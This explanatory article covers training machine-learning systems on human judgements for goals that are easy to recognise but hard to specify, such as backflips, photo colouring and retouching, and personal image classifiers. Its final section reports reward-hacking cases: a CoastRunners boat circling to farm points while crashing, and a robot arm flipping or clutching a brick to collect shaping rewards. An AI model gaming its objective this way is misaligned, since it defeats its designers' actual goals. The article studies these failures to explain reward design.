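# Human-in-the-loop training for tasks where the goal is easy to recognise but hard to specify or label

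## Goals that are easy to recognise but hard to specify or label

Human-in-the-loop training is a family of machine-learning methods in which people judge a system's outputs during training and the system learns from those judgements. It suits tasks whose goal people recognise at once in a result but cannot write down as a formula or supply as a set of correct answers. Examples of such goals are a clean backflip, a well-peeled potato and a natural-looking photograph.

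In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) wanted Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, to do repeated backflips and land upright each time. Anyone who watches a video of an attempt can tell whether the flip is good. Controlling the robot through a flip is harder, because a person would have to choose the force on three joints from moment to moment, in a body unlike any human one.

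Writing a formula for a good flip is hard too, though not impossible. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), a post announcing the work, includes one that took the researchers two hours to write. At every instant it awards the robot

$$r = b\,(1 + 0.3h + 0.1v + 0.05s)$$

where $b$ is the speed at which the body rolls backwards, $h$ is its height, $v$ measures how hard the joints push in the direction they are already moving, and $s$ is the speed at which the robot slides backwards. Nothing in the formula refers to landing upright or to how the movement looks. A robot trained on it did flip, but much less elegantly than the one trained on human judgements, which took less than an hour of a person's time.

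### Four ways to convey a goal

A person can convey a goal to a machine through labels, demonstrations, a reward function or judgements of its output. These methods differ mainly in what the person has to know or be able to do.

A label is the correct answer attached to one input, such as the word "cat" attached to a photograph. In supervised learning, an algorithm adjusts a model until its outputs match the labels on a large set of examples, in the hope that the model will also be right about new inputs. Andersen and Maalej (2023) note in *Design Patterns for Machine Learning Based Systems with Human-in-the-Loop* that this often takes many labels, which are slow and expensive to collect. Labelling also requires that a right answer exists and that the person labelling knows it. For Hopper, the inputs would be the robot's position and speed at each instant, and the labels would be the right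 joint forces, which nobody knows.

A demonstration is a recording of a person doing the task. Imitation learning uses such recordings to train a policy, the rule (usually a neural network) by which a system chooses its next action from what it observes. Its simplest form, behavioural cloning, is supervised learning with the demonstrator's action at each moment as the label. In *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks*, Zhang, Torabi and colleagues (2021) describe how its errors compound. Once the system drifts into situations missing from the recordings, it has no examples to copy and drifts further. A less direct form, inverse reinforcement learning, infers from the recordings what the demonstrator was trying to achieve and trains the system to pursue that goal.

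Either way, somebody has to be able to perform the task. *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions* (2026) lists hard-to-operate robots and a shortage of skilled experts as common obstacles. Stanford's lecture slides *Learning Rewards* add that the expert's body may move differently from the robot's.

A reward function is a formula or program that scores what the system does, like the backflip formula above. In reinforcement learning, the system acts by trial and error, and an algorithm changes its policy to raise the total reward. The person does not need to know how to do the task, but must express the goal in quantities that the machine can measure. Christiano and colleagues give the example of a robot scrambling an egg. The reward would have to be a function of the robot's sensor readings, and it is far from clear which function of pixels and joint angles would measure how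 well the egg is scrambled.

The fourth way is to let the system try and have a person judge the result. Zhang and colleagues liken this person to a sports coach, who usually cannot perform at the athlete's level but whose comments still help. The judge may score each attempt or only say which of two is better. Christiano and colleagues chose comparisons because people found it much easier to give consistent comparisons than consistent scores. Their judges watched pairs of one- to two-second clips, each cut from a trajectory, which is the full record of observations and actions in one attempt.

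People judge slowly, however, and reinforcement learning can take hundreds or thousands of hours of practice. The usual remedy is a reward model, a neural network trained to predict the human judgements, which then scores the rest of the practice in the judge's place. Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018), in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, describe this as separating what the system should achieve from how to achieve it. The judge therefore does not have to solve credit assignment, the hard problem of working out which of many earlier actions caused an outcome. If the judge sees Hopper land on its head, the learning algorithm has to find out through further attempts which joint pushed too late.

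Designers can combine these methods. Brown, Ek and Mullins (2025), in *Learning from Preferences and Mixed Demonstrations in General Settings*, found that training on several kinds of feedback together was often better than training on one. Some of the systems that Zhang and colleagues survey learn a rough version of the goal from demonstrations, then refine it using comparisons.

### Other meanings of "human in the loop"

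The phrase "human in the loop" also covers two practices in which people do a different job. One is active learning, which makes labelling faster. As Andersen and Maalej describe it, an algorithm ranks many unlabelled inputs by how much labelling each one would probably improve the model, often by looking for the inputs the model is least certain about. A person labels the inputs at the top of the list, the model trains again, and the cycle repeats until the budget runs out or the model is accurate enough. The person still supplies correct answers, but for fewer inputs.

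The other practice is oversight of a finished system. For example, a doctor accepts or rejects a program's suggested diagnosis, or a moderator reviews forum posts that a classifier can't classify confidently. *Article 14* of the European Union's AI Act, as published by the European Commission, requires that the people overseeing a high-risk system be able to override its output or halt it with a stop button. For remote biometric identification, two competent people must normally confirm a match before anyone acts on it. The purpose of this oversight is to catch bad decisions, and the system need not learn from them. Oversight can overlap slightly with training, since a company can store its users' corrections and retrain on them later.

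### Which tasks belong to the class

Training on judgements takes up people's time, and it is worth that cost only for some tasks. They meet three conditions:

1. Judges can rank outputs fairly consistently.
2. Nobody can write down the rule by which they rank them.
3. Either there is no single correct answer for each input, or nobody is able to demonstrate one.

Peeling with a knife meets all three. In *How to Peel with a Knife*, Lin, Deng and colleagues (2026) trained a robot arm to peel cucumbers, apples and potatoes. People can judge a strip of peel by looking at it, but their judgement combines thickness, continuity, smoothness and defects in a way that no single measurement captures. There is also no single correct stroke, because a given potato can be peeled well in many ways. People could demonstrate the task by steering the arm remotely, and the researchers began with such demonstrations.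 They then used human judgement to improve the quality of peels that the robot could already make.

Even this task only partly meets the conditions. Part of the rule can be written down, because the thickness of a peel at a given point has a clear geometric meaning, so Lin and colleagues had thickness rated separately from the look of the whole peel. They also note that different observers may weight the factors differently. To keep the ratings consistent, they had a single expert supply all of them under a fixed rubric. The robot was therefore trained to one expert's standard, which another cook might not share.

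When one of the conditions fails, either a simpler method will do or the judgements are worthless. Leike and colleagues mention examples of both. The game StarCraft II ends with a clear winner, so a program can score success and reinforcement learning can use that score directly. Telling cats from dogs in photographs has some features of the class, since people do it without effort and would struggle to write the rule. But each photograph has one right answer that almost anyone can give, so labels are enough. The effects of introducing a new gene into an ecosystem arrive so late that nobody could rank two attempts by looking at them. Leike and colleagues list this task with machine code and corporate networks as things that people cannot easily evaluate without help.

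### Why recognising can be easier than producing

In *Tacit Knowing* (1962), the chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi observed that people know things they cannot tell. A cyclist can keep her balance without being able to explain how, and may even believe an entirely wrong theory of it. Similarly, people can pick out a friend at a glance, although any description of the friend would fit millions of strangers. British police at the time had witnesses assemble a suspect's likeness from a file of 550 facial characteristics, but used the resulting picture only as one clue among others. Polanyi also recounts that the spy Klaus Fuchs hesitated over photographs of Gold, his suspected accomplice, and recognised him only when shown a film of him walking.

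Polanyi explains this by how attention works. Someone who recognises a face relies on its features while attending to the whole, and cannot attend to the features themselves at the same time. To state the rule, they would have to examine the features separately, but a feature looks different in isolation than it does as part of the face. Polanyi thought such knowledge could be analysed to some extent, since motion studies can identify some of the movements that make up a skill, but he held that these studies are always incomplete. The two-hour backflip formula fits that description rather well. Polanyi also remarked that definitions of outward things must ultimately rest on pointing at examples, and that the pupil has to bridge the gap between the examples and the idea. Training on judgements also relies on examples, and the reward model has to bridge the same gap.

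Two years later, Justice Potter Stewart of the US Supreme Court expressed this idea in its best-known form. Nico Jacobellis had been charged with obscenity for showing Louis Malle's film *Les Amants* in Ohio, and the Court ruled that the film was not obscene. In his concurring opinion, reprinted in UMKC's *Regulation of Obscenity*, Stewart wrote that the Court had been "trying to define what may be indefinable". He declined to define hard-core pornography, doubting that he could ever do so intelligibly, and added, "But I know it when I see it". According to MTSU's *Jacobellis v. Ohio*, he later lamented that the phrase might become his epitaph.

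The justice who wrote that opinion was confident in his own judgement, but the nine justices did not agree with one another, which bears on the condition of consistent ranking. They applied a variety of tests, and for long periods no single approach had a majority. In 1973, in *Miller v. California*, five justices settled on a test with several parts. They left one part, whether the material is patently offensive, to the values of the community. The test therefore relied partly on a written rule and partly on people's judgement, much as the ratings of the peeling robot did.

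Polanyi's argument explains why people cannot state the rule they use, but it does not show that judging takes less effort than doing. Leike and colleagues state that their approach assumes this, because they expect evaluating an outcome to be easier than producing the right behaviour for many tasks. They allow exceptions such as yes-or-no questions, which have so few possible answers that checking an answer is not much easier than producing one, unless the judge also wants an explanation.

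They support this with an analogy from computer science. Finding a round trip through a network that visits every point exactly once can take exponential time with known algorithms, but checking a proposed trip is quick. Problems whose solutions can be checked quickly form the class NP, and most computer scientists believe that some of them cannot be solved quickly.

The analogy is weaker than it looks, because NP contains only problems whose solutions are easy to check. For other problems, checking a solution can be harder than producing one. Anyone can write a program that eventually stops, but no method can determine, for every program, whether it stops. A defender of the assumption can answer that a judge does not have to cope with every program and can ask for a plainer version of an unclear one. That seems right as long as bad results look unclear, but it fails when training produces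 bad results that look good.

Ordinary tasks also vary in how hard they are to check compared with how hard they are to do. In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* (2025), Wei points out that a sudoku is slow to solve but quick to check, that adding two 900-digit numbers takes about as long as checking the sum, and that a diet of bison and broccoli takes a moment to propose but years to test. Wei argues that AI is easier to train on tasks that are easier to verify. It helps if everyone agrees on what a good solution is, if checking takes seconds, and if many solutions can be checked at once. Backflips and peels meet only some of these conditions. The judges in the 2017 experiments took only three to five seconds per comparison on average, but there is no answer key to settle disagreements about elegance, and one person cannot judge thousands of flips at once. A reward model can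 score that many, but its scores are only as good as its predictions of the person's judgments.

The assumption that people can recognise good performance more easily than they can produce it has to be tested experimentally for each task. Zhang and colleagues report that people trained a system to play an Atari bowling game by approving or disapproving of its play, and it became better at the game than they were. But on the Atari game Q*bert, the system that Christiano and colleagues trained with human comparisons never learned to beat the first level, possibly because short clips of the game are confusing to watch.

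The result can also depend on how researchers ask the question. *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) starts from the fact that people have limited attention, so they teach some aspects of a task better than others. In its user study, the robot recovered people's goals more accurately when its comparisons targeted the neglected aspects, and more accurately still when people also received explanations.

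## Why labelled datasets fail for some vision tasks

Labels are enough for telling cats from dogs, but not for every vision task. A black-and-white photograph may have many good colourings, and skilled photographers edit the same picture differently. Only the person who asks for pictures of "gourmet tuna" knows which ones should count. In these cases, a system trained on any number of labels can still produce output that people dislike.

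### One input with many good outputs

Supervised training for colouring black-and-white photographs needs no hand labelling, because a program can remove the colour from any colour photograph to make the input and keep the original as the label. But in *Colorful Image Colorization*, Zhang, Isola and Efros (2016) noted that earlier systems trained this way tended to produce washed-out pictures. They traced the problem to how training scored errors.

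The usual score is squared error, the sum of the squared differences between output and label. Let $Y$ be the true colour of an object, which varies among photographs that look alike in black and white, and let $c$ be the one colour that a model gives for all of them. If $\mu$ is the average of $Y$, the expected squared error is

$$\mathbb{E}\|Y-c\|^2 = \mathbb{E}\|Y-\mu\|^2 + \|\mu-c\|^2$$

The cross term is zero because deviations from an average cancel out. The first term on the right is the spread of the true colours, which the model cannot change. The second is zero only when $c=\mu$, so the best answer is the average, even if no object has that colour.

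Suppose a ball is pure red in half of the photographs and pure blue in the other half. In amounts of red, green and blue, these colours are (1,0,0) and (0,0,1), and their average is (0.5,0,0.5), a dull purple. Predicting purple gives a squared error of 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.5 for every photograph. Always predicting red gives an error of 0 for half of the photographs and 2 for the other half, which averages to 1, and always predicting blue gives the same average. Training to minimise squared error therefore favours purple, although no ball is purple and anyone who looked at the picture would prefer red or blue.

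With real photographs, averaging many plausible colours gives something greyish. Zhang, Isola and Efros instead had their network predict a probability for each of 313 colours at every pixel. The final image still needed one colour per pixel. Averaging the predicted colours gave a sepia tone, and taking the most probable colour gave vivid but patchy results, such as red splotches on a bus, so they used a compromise between the two. They also gave rare colours more weight in training, because most pixels in photographs show things with dull colours, such as clouds, pavement and walls.

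They then showed people a real photograph next to a recoloured version, for one second each, and asked which was fake. Perfect colouring would fool people half of the time. Their network fooled them in 32% of trials, against 21% for the same network trained on squared error. But the squared-error network scored higher on a measure of closeness to the original colours, with 91.2 out of 100. The more convincing network scored 89.5, hardly better than the 89.1 for leaving every pixel grey.

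Averaging also blurs pictures. In super-resolution, a program enlarges a small image and must invent the missing detail. Many different textures of grass or fur would shrink to the same few pixels, and their average is a smooth smear. *Photo-Realistic Single Image Super-Resolution Using a Generative Adversarial Network* (Ledig, Theis and colleagues, 2016) describes two networks that enlarge images to four times their width and height. One was trained on squared error. The other, SRGAN, was trained with an adversarial loss, in which a second network, the discriminator, learned to tell enlarged images from real photographs, and the first learned to produce images that the discriminator would classify as real. SRGAN's training also compared images by the features that an image-recognition network extracts from them, rather than pixel by pixel.

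The researchers asked 26 people to rate the results from 1 (bad) to 5 (excellent). They also computed the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), which rises as squared error falls. The results for 100 test photographs were:

| Method | PSNR (decibels) | Average human rating |
|---|---|---|
| Bicubic interpolation, a simple formula | 25.94 | 1.47 |
| Network trained on squared error | 27.58 | 2.29 |
| SRGAN | 25.16 | 3.56 |
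| Original photograph | infinite | 4.46 |

SRGAN scored worse on PSNR than a formula that involves no learning, but people rated it far above every other method tested. A smaller test on 14 images measured the effect of each of its two changes. Adding the adversarial loss to squared error raised the average rating from 2.98 to 3.43, and replacing the pixel comparison with the feature comparison raised it to 3.72.

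### The trade-off between accuracy and realism

Blau and Michaeli (2017) proved in *The Perception-Distortion Tradeoff* that changing the measure of similarity between images does not remove the conflict. They consider a program that receives a damaged image and produces an estimate $\hat X$ of the original $X$, and define two quantities.

Distortion is the average dissimilarity between estimate and original, $\mathbb{E}[\Delta(X,\hat X)]$, where $\Delta$ can be squared error or any other measure that is zero for identical images. Perceptual quality does not involve the original at all. It is the distance $d(p_X, p_{\hat X})$ between the distribution of natural images and the distribution of the program's outputs, and a lower value is better. This corresponds to a test like the one for colourisation. If an ideal observer sees an image and has to say whether it is real, the probability of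 a correct answer is

$$p_{\text{success}} = \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}\,d_{\text{TV}}(p_X, p_{\hat X})$$

where $d_{\text{TV}}$, the total-variation distance, runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions that do not overlap. At zero distance the observer can do no better than toss a coin.

The theorem concerns the best perceptual quality that any program can reach while keeping its distortion at or below $D$:

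$$P(D) = \min\big\{\, d(p_X, p_{\hat X}) \;:\; \mathbb{E}[\Delta(X,\hat X)] \le D \,\big\}$$

The minimum covers every program that sees only the damaged image. Blau and Michaeli prove that $P(D)$ never rises as $D$ grows, since a looser limit only adds programs to choose from, and that it is convex for most common choices of $d$. A convex curve that never rises must keep falling until it reaches its lowest point, so every gain in realism along the curve means losing some accuracy. The tradeoff is steepest at the ends, where a program that is already very accurate must give up a lot of realism for a little more accuracy, and the reverse holds for one that is already very realistic.

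Blau and Michaeli show that when the damage destroys information, no measure of distortion guarantees that the most accurate program will also be perfectly realistic, though this can happen in particular cases. Forbidding averaging does not guarantee realism either. In an experiment on noisy handwritten digits, with some blank images mixed in, they had a program always choose the single most probable original. As the noise increased, it chose a blank image more and more often.

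A closer match to the original can look worse, because a program lowers its expected error by choosing a compromise between the possible originals. If a ball could be either red or blue, purple is closer on average to its true colour than red is, but purple makes the picture look fake.

For squared error, Blau and Michaeli also put a limit on the price of realism. Perfect realism never requires more than twice the lowest possible error, and a program can achieve it by picking at random from the possible originals in proportion to their probability. The ball reaches this limit exactly. Tossing a coin between red and blue gives the right mix of colours and an expected error of 1, twice that of purple. *Flow Map Denoisers* (2026) gives a later result, from 2021, that describes the whole curve when $d$ is the Wasserstein-2 distance, which measures how far one distribution would have to move to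 become the other:

$$D(P) = D^* + \big(\max\{P^*-P,\,0\}\big)^2$$

$D^*$ is the lowest possible squared error, and $P^*$ is how far the averaged images are from natural ones. The extra error grows with the square of the gap closed, so closing half of the gap to realism adds a quarter of the error that closing all of it would add.

When Blau and Michaeli plotted 16 super-resolution methods by distortion and realism, the region of low distortion and high realism was also empty. Among the methods closest to that region, those with lower distortion had worse realism. Methods farther away could improve on both. Training on squared error is therefore a reasonable way to improve a poor system, and starts to do harm only once the system is fairly good.

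### Experts who give different answers

Unlike a colour photograph, which has one true original, an edited photograph has no single correct version. In *Learning Photographic Global Tonal Adjustment*, Bychkovsky, Paris and colleagues collected 5,000 unprocessed photographs and paid five people to adjust the tones of every one to look pleasing, like a postcard. This dataset, MIT-Adobe FiveK, became a standard one for automatic photo editing. The five retouchers were photography students at an art school with extensive training on the editing software, though later papers call them experts or professionals.

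The retouchers' versions of one photograph ranged from a sunset mood to a daylight look. On a colour scale where black and white are 100 apart and people can just notice a difference of 2.3, the edited versions differed from the original by 5.5 on average and from each other by 3.3, more than half as much. In the most extreme case, two versions of the same picture were 23.5 apart.

One option is to treat a single retoucher's version as the "correct" label. Researchers usually use Retoucher C's, as *Image Enhancement Based on Pigment Representation* (2025) does. Bychkovsky and colleagues chose C for their main tests because viewers had ranked C highly. A model trained on these labels learns to edit like C, and a benchmark that measures distance from C's version penalises a good edit in E's style. Another option is to average the five versions, but this puts the photograph halfway between sunset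 and day, which is the same mistake as the purple ball.

A vote might give a better standard, though still a noisy one. In *DEAR* (Plohotnuk, Panshin and colleagues, 2025), 13,648 people compared the five versions and an automatic edit in pairs, with 25 votes on each pair. E's versions won 57.9% of their comparisons, C's 57.2%, D's 52.1%, A's 50.1% and B's 43.7%. C, the customary standard, therefore came second, and even E's versions lost about two comparisons in five. When the researchers repeatedly redrew votes at random from those cast, the new majority matched the original only about 90% of the time, which they take as a practical ceiling for any model that predicts the majority. Their best model reached 81%.

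Existing programs for rating image quality did worse. The best of those tested reached 73%, no better than measuring how much neighbouring pixels differ. They had learned to detect damage such as noise and blur, on which people mostly agree. That is little help in comparing edits of one photograph, which can all be free of damage.

FiveK still offers some support for using labels, since one could treat each retoucher's edits as a separate set of correct answers. Bychkovsky and colleagues reduced the average error in predicting C's tones from 16.3 for unedited photographs to 4.7. When they started from a model of E's style and learned how C differed, as few as three of C's edits improved the prediction. *PerTouch* (2025) likewise tests one model on the styles of all five retouchers. This works when the system knows whose taste to follow and has that person's edits to learn from. It is harder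 with ordinary users, because even one person's past edits may not define a single style. *RefRetouch* (2026) notes that these edits are often diverse and inconsistent.

### A concept that one person has in mind

A sushi chef and a graduate student may disagree about whether a carefully made tuna sandwich is gourmet tuna. Neither is wrong, but the student's labels won't help a chef who wants a program to search for inspiring dishes. Image datasets usually settle such questions by a majority vote of crowd workers, people paid to label images online. In *Agile Modeling* (Stretcu, Vendrow and colleagues, 2023), the person who wanted the classifier labelled the images instead.

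Fourteen volunteers each took a different concept, from pie charts to healthy dishes, and interpreted it as they liked. Each volunteer first typed phrases for what belonged and what did not, such as "seared tuna" and "canned tuna". The system found matching pictures among 100 million from the web, and the volunteer marked 100 of them as in or out. A small classifier then learned from these ratings, using features from a model trained to match images with text. In each of five rounds of active learning, the volunteer rated another 100 pictures that the classifier was uncertain about.

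The whole process took 600 ratings and 24 minutes on average, including computing time. A baseline scored each picture only by how well it matched the concept's name. The volunteers' classifiers beat this baseline by at least 3% after five minutes and by 16% at the end. The measure was the area under the precision-recall curve, which reaches 1 if a classifier ranks every wanted picture above every unwanted one.

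The researchers then gave the same job to crowd workers, with instructions in which the volunteers explained the difficult cases. Toubal, Avinash and colleagues (2024), in *Modeling Collaborator*, a follow-up involving some of the same people, list the scores by concept. Some of them are:

| Concept | Volunteer, about 600 ratings | Crowd, about 600 | Crowd, about 3,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop sign | 0.70 | 0.57 | 0.55 |
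| Healthy dish | 0.59 | 0.49 | 0.47 |
| Gourmet tuna | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.35 |
| Home fragrance | 0.62 | 0.60 | 0.69 |
| Hand pointing | 0.50 | 0.56 | 0.58 |
| Average of 7 hard concepts | 0.60 | 0.57 | 0.54 |
| Average of 7 easy concepts | 0.76 | 0.72 | 0.77 |

Collecting five times as many crowd ratings raised the average score on easy concepts but lowered it slightly on hard ones. This makes sense if the crowd had a different concept in mind, since extra labels would then reinforce the wrong one. Even stop signs caused trouble, because the volunteer counted only real signs in traffic and excluded drawings and posters.

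The evidence is modest, though, because each concept had only one volunteer, and the larger crowd beat the volunteer on two of the seven hard concepts. "Hard" meant only that matching pictures to the concept's name worked badly, so the group includes astronauts and block towers, which are hardly subjective. The volunteers also rated the test pictures. That is the right standard for somebody who wants a personal classifier, but it also rewards a classifier for repeating the volunteer's mistakes. The volunteers' ratings were also labels, so the experiment is stronger evidence against buying labels from strangers than against using labels at all.

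Toubal and colleagues tried to reduce the work further with a system in which a language model breaks the concept into simple questions, such as whether a picture shows food and whether the food is tuna. A second model answers the questions from the picture, and the language model then labels the picture as matching the concept or not. The user labels only 100 pictures, which are used to choose among six versions of this procedure. Classifiers trained on about 3,000 of the automatic labels averaged 0.60 on the hard concepts, the same as those trained on the volunteers' own ratings, and 0.73 on the easy ones.

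Both systems assume that users know what they mean from the start. For *Agile Deliberation*, Wang, Stretcu and colleagues (2025) interviewed content moderators and found that moderators refine their definitions by looking at borderline cases. Their system shows users batches of such cases, for example salads with creamy dressing for someone defining healthy food. Users rate each case and explain where they disagree with the classifier, and a language model rewrites the definition to fit. The definition is text that both the user and the classifier, a vision-language model, can read.

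Nine people with no moderation experience each took part in two 90-minute sessions, one with this system and one in which they searched for borderline pictures themselves. Results were measured by average F1 score, which combines the share of chosen pictures that are right with the share of right pictures that are chosen. With the system, the score rose from 0.48 to 0.58 for healthy food and from 0.48 to 0.59 for "paid to play", a type of clickbait that promises unrealistic rewards. When people searched by hand, it rose from 0.43 to 0.51 for clickbait but fell from 0.82 to 0.79 for healthy food. One participant said of the search, "sometimes I don't know what is the borderline for my definitions".

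Before anyone refined a definition of healthy food, the same model agreed far better with one group of participants (0.82) than with the other (0.48). The groups were tiny, but this is probably because the first group's idea of healthy food was closer to the model's default. A dataset collected at the start of a session would also have missed anything people changed their minds about during it.

### Whether generative models have solved the problem

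One could reasonably object that these difficulties belong to older training methods. Adversarial losses and large generative models don't have to average possible outputs, and they produce sharp, colourful pictures.

The reply is largely right about blur and washed-out colour. The ratings of SRGAN support it, and Blau and Michaeli show why the method works. Adding an adversarial loss to a measure of distortion approximates their trade-off, and the relative weight of the two terms determines where the system falls on the curve. The theorem does not set that weight, so people have to choose it, and the right choice differs between medical images and holiday photos. Ledig and colleagues warn that a system that invents fine detail may be less suitable for medical images or surveillance, where a viewer could mistake the invented detail for evidence.

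An adversarial loss rewards outputs that the discriminator cannot tell from the training images, so it teaches a generator what is typical of them. Blau and Michaeli point out that a program could score perfectly on realism by ignoring its input and returning random natural photographs. Showing the discriminator the input as well prevents this, but the generator still learns to match the dataset, so one trained on ordinary holiday snapshots would produce ordinary snapshots. A generator that perfectly matched the FiveK retouchers would give a photograph retoucher A's look one time in five and retoucher B's just as often, although viewers liked B's versions less.

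*Probabilistic Image Colorization* (2017) describes a model that samples several vivid colourings of one photograph. This avoids averaging the possible colours, which can make a ball that should be red or blue come out purple. The user still has to pick a favourite, and that choice contains information about what they want that the training photographs lack.

A harder objection is that users can tell large models what they want, which reduces the number of labels needed. A person whose idea of healthy food excludes creamy salads can say so, and newer models will probably follow such instructions better than the 2025 model that Wang and colleagues used. But people must know their own rule well enough to state it, and the participants in that study often discovered theirs only by reacting to pictures. A more capable model would still need some sign of which group's idea of healthy food to use.

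*ATune* (2026) compares automatic edits of FiveK photographs with C's versions, using pixel distance and a model that rates picture quality. Its own edits are about as far from C's in pixel distance as the unedited photographs are, but the rating model scores them higher than C's. It also scores edits by two leading general-purpose models higher than C's. If C's versions were the labels, all these edits would count as failures. The higher scores don't establish that the photograph's owner would prefer the edits, so developers of image generators also train on the choices of people who have seen the results.

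## Why written reward functions fail for some control tasks

In control tasks such as driving or stacking bricks, a designer can replace labels with a reward function computed from sensor or simulator data. This function may fail because nothing measures the property people care about, because the formula leaves something out, or because the reward comes too rarely for the machine to learn. When rewards are rare, designers often add extra ones to guide the machine towards the goal, but these can create new gaps in the formula.

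### Properties that nothing measures

Suppose a robot has to drape a cloth neatly over a table. No sensor measures neatness. The designer could reward the robot for the area the cloth covers, but a cloth can cover the whole table and still be crumpled. A penalty for creases would need a program that finds creases in an image, and somebody would have to decide which ones look untidy.

Even a simpler quantity, such as an object's position, may be unavailable to a reward function. In *Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation*, Popov, Heess and colleagues (2017) trained a simulated robot arm to stack one Lego Duplo brick on another. The simulator supplied the exact position of both bricks, but the researchers note that a real robot would need extra instruments to find them. A brick's position, unlike neatness, has a clear definition, so engineers can install instruments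 to measure it.

### What the formula leaves out

CoastRunners is a video game about boat racing. Most people take the goal to be finishing the race quickly, ahead of the other boats, but the game awards points for hitting targets along the route and none for progress around the course. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes what happened when researchers used the score as a reward, on the assumption that it would reflect how well the boat raced. At each instant $t$, the reward was in effect

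$$r_t = \sum_i p_i\,h_i(t)$$

where $p_i$ is the number of points for target $i$, and $h_i(t)$ is 1 if the boat hits that target at that instant and 0 otherwise.

The targets reappear after a boat hits them. The trained boat found a lagoon with three targets and drove in a circle, timed to hit each target as it reappeared. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, yet on average it scored 20% more than human players.

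A simplified calculation shows why circling can score more than finishing. If every target is worth $p$ points and a boat hits $N$ of them in a normal race, finishing earns $Np$. Each circle hits three targets, so $k$ circles earn $3kp$, which is more once $k$ exceeds $N/3$. With 30 targets on the route, the boat would be ahead after its eleventh circle. Fires and collisions don't directly reduce the score, because the formula has no term for them. A better learning algorithm would not have helped, since it would only have found more efficient ways to collect points. OpenAI suggests that a very small amount of human feedback might have stopped the circling.

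### Rare rewards and the hints that replace them

The obvious reward for stacking bricks is 1 when they are stacked and 0 otherwise. This specifies the goal completely, but the arm in Popov and colleagues' experiment learned nothing from it. Each attempt lasted 7.5 seconds, or 150 steps, and an arm that moves at random is very unlikely to pick up a brick and stack it in that time. Almost every attempt therefore scored 0, so the algorithm had no basis for ranking one above another.

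The researchers added rewards for getting partway, a practice known as reward shaping. At each step the arm received

$$r = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if the bricks are stacked}\\ 0.25 & \text{if the first brick is at least 3 cm above the table}\\ 0.125 & \text{if the fingers are in place around the first brick}\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

With these rewards, the arm learned to grasp the brick but not to stack it. It learned the whole task only when the reward also included terms that rose smoothly as the fingers approached the first brick and as that brick approached the second.

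While they were designing these terms, the arm learned to flip the brick over. They traced this to a grasping reward that used the wrong reference point on the brick. A program can only measure a brick's height at some chosen point, and although they do not print the faulty formula, a point on the underside would produce this behaviour. Let $z$ be the height of the underside, and suppose the arm earns 0.25 at every step when $z$ is greater than some threshold $c$:

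1. When the brick stands upright on the table, $z$ is 0 and the arm earns nothing.
2. When the arm lifts the brick high enough, $z$ exceeds $c$, and the arm earns 0.25 per step for as long as it keeps hold.
3. When the arm turns the brick upside down on the table, the underside is on top and $z$ equals the height of the brick. If $c$ is lower than that, the arm earns 0.25 per step without holding anything.

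Under this formula, flipping the brick is the best way to earn the grasping reward, because it earns as much as lifting with no risk of dropping the brick. An arm that flips the brick at step 50 collects 25 points by the end of the attempt. Stacking would earn four times as much per step, but an arm that has never stacked a brick has never received that reward.

In another failure, the arm held on to the brick instead of stacking it, because letting go ended the grasping reward before the stacking reward began. This can happen with the listed values. With $n$ steps left, holding the brick earns $0.25n$, while trying to stack it earns nearly $n$ if the attempt succeeds and little if the brick falls. Trying is therefore worthwhile only if it succeeds more than about a quarter of the time. Early in training the arm succeeds less often than that, so the grasping reward would discourage it from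 practising stacking.

Some hints are safe. Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, cite a result from 1999 that a hint leaves the best policy unchanged if it has the form

$$F(s,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

where $s$ and $s'$ are the situations before and after a step, $\Phi$ is a score for how promising a situation is, and $\gamma$ is the discount factor, a number up to 1 that makes later rewards count for less. If $\gamma$ is 1, a boat that drives in a circle gains nothing from such hints, because it loses on the way back whatever it gained on the way out. DeepMind (2020) describes the targets in CoastRunners as hints that broke this rule. Following the rule would still not have helped without a correct reward for finishing the race, since safe hints only preserve the goal that the designer has already written.

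Popov and colleagues also trained the arm without hints by starting each attempt somewhere along the path of a controller that could already stack bricks, so the arm often started close to success. It then learned from the plain success reward within a million steps, or less than an hour on 16 simulated robots. But this method requires a person or a program that can already do the task.

### How experts write rewards

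Two studies suggest that these mistakes are common. For *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) surveyed 24 reinforcement learning practitioners and found that 92% had designed their latest reward by trial and error. The researchers then watched 30 people with training in the field, mostly graduate students, design a reward for a simple game.

In the game, a simulated creature moves around a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. It is hungry unless it ate on the last step, and it can eat only when it is not thirsty. At each step it has a one in ten chance of becoming thirsty. The goal is to avoid hunger for as many of 200 steps as possible. Participants had an hour to choose a learning algorithm, its settings and a reward for each of four states: hungry and thirsty, only hungry, only thirsty, and neither.

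Rewarding the creature only for not being hungry would have worked with any of the algorithms offered, but 97% of participants added hints. 53% submitted rewards that failed to express the task for at least some positions of the food and water. One participant chose −1 for hungry and thirsty, 0.3 for only hungry, −0.35 for only thirsty and 1 for neither. The best policy under these rewards is to stay at the water and drink forever, even though the ranking looks sensible.

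By a rough calculation, the creature can earn more reward per step by staying at the water than by making trips to the food. Suppose the food is nine steps from the water, the longest distance in the smaller of the two grids used. Staying at the water earns about 0.3 per step. On a trip that goes well, the creature earns 2.7 on the way to the food, about 10 while it eats until it gets thirsty, and −9 as it walks back hungry and thirsty. The total is 3.7 points in about 28 steps, or 0.13 per step. Most trips go worse, because the creature has a 61% chance of becoming thirsty before it reaches the food.

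Booth and colleagues found that 83% of participants chose reward values by asking how good each situation was, and only 30% mentioned how rewards add up over time. The participants could tell good situations from bad ones, but had trouble choosing values whose sum favoured the right behaviour.

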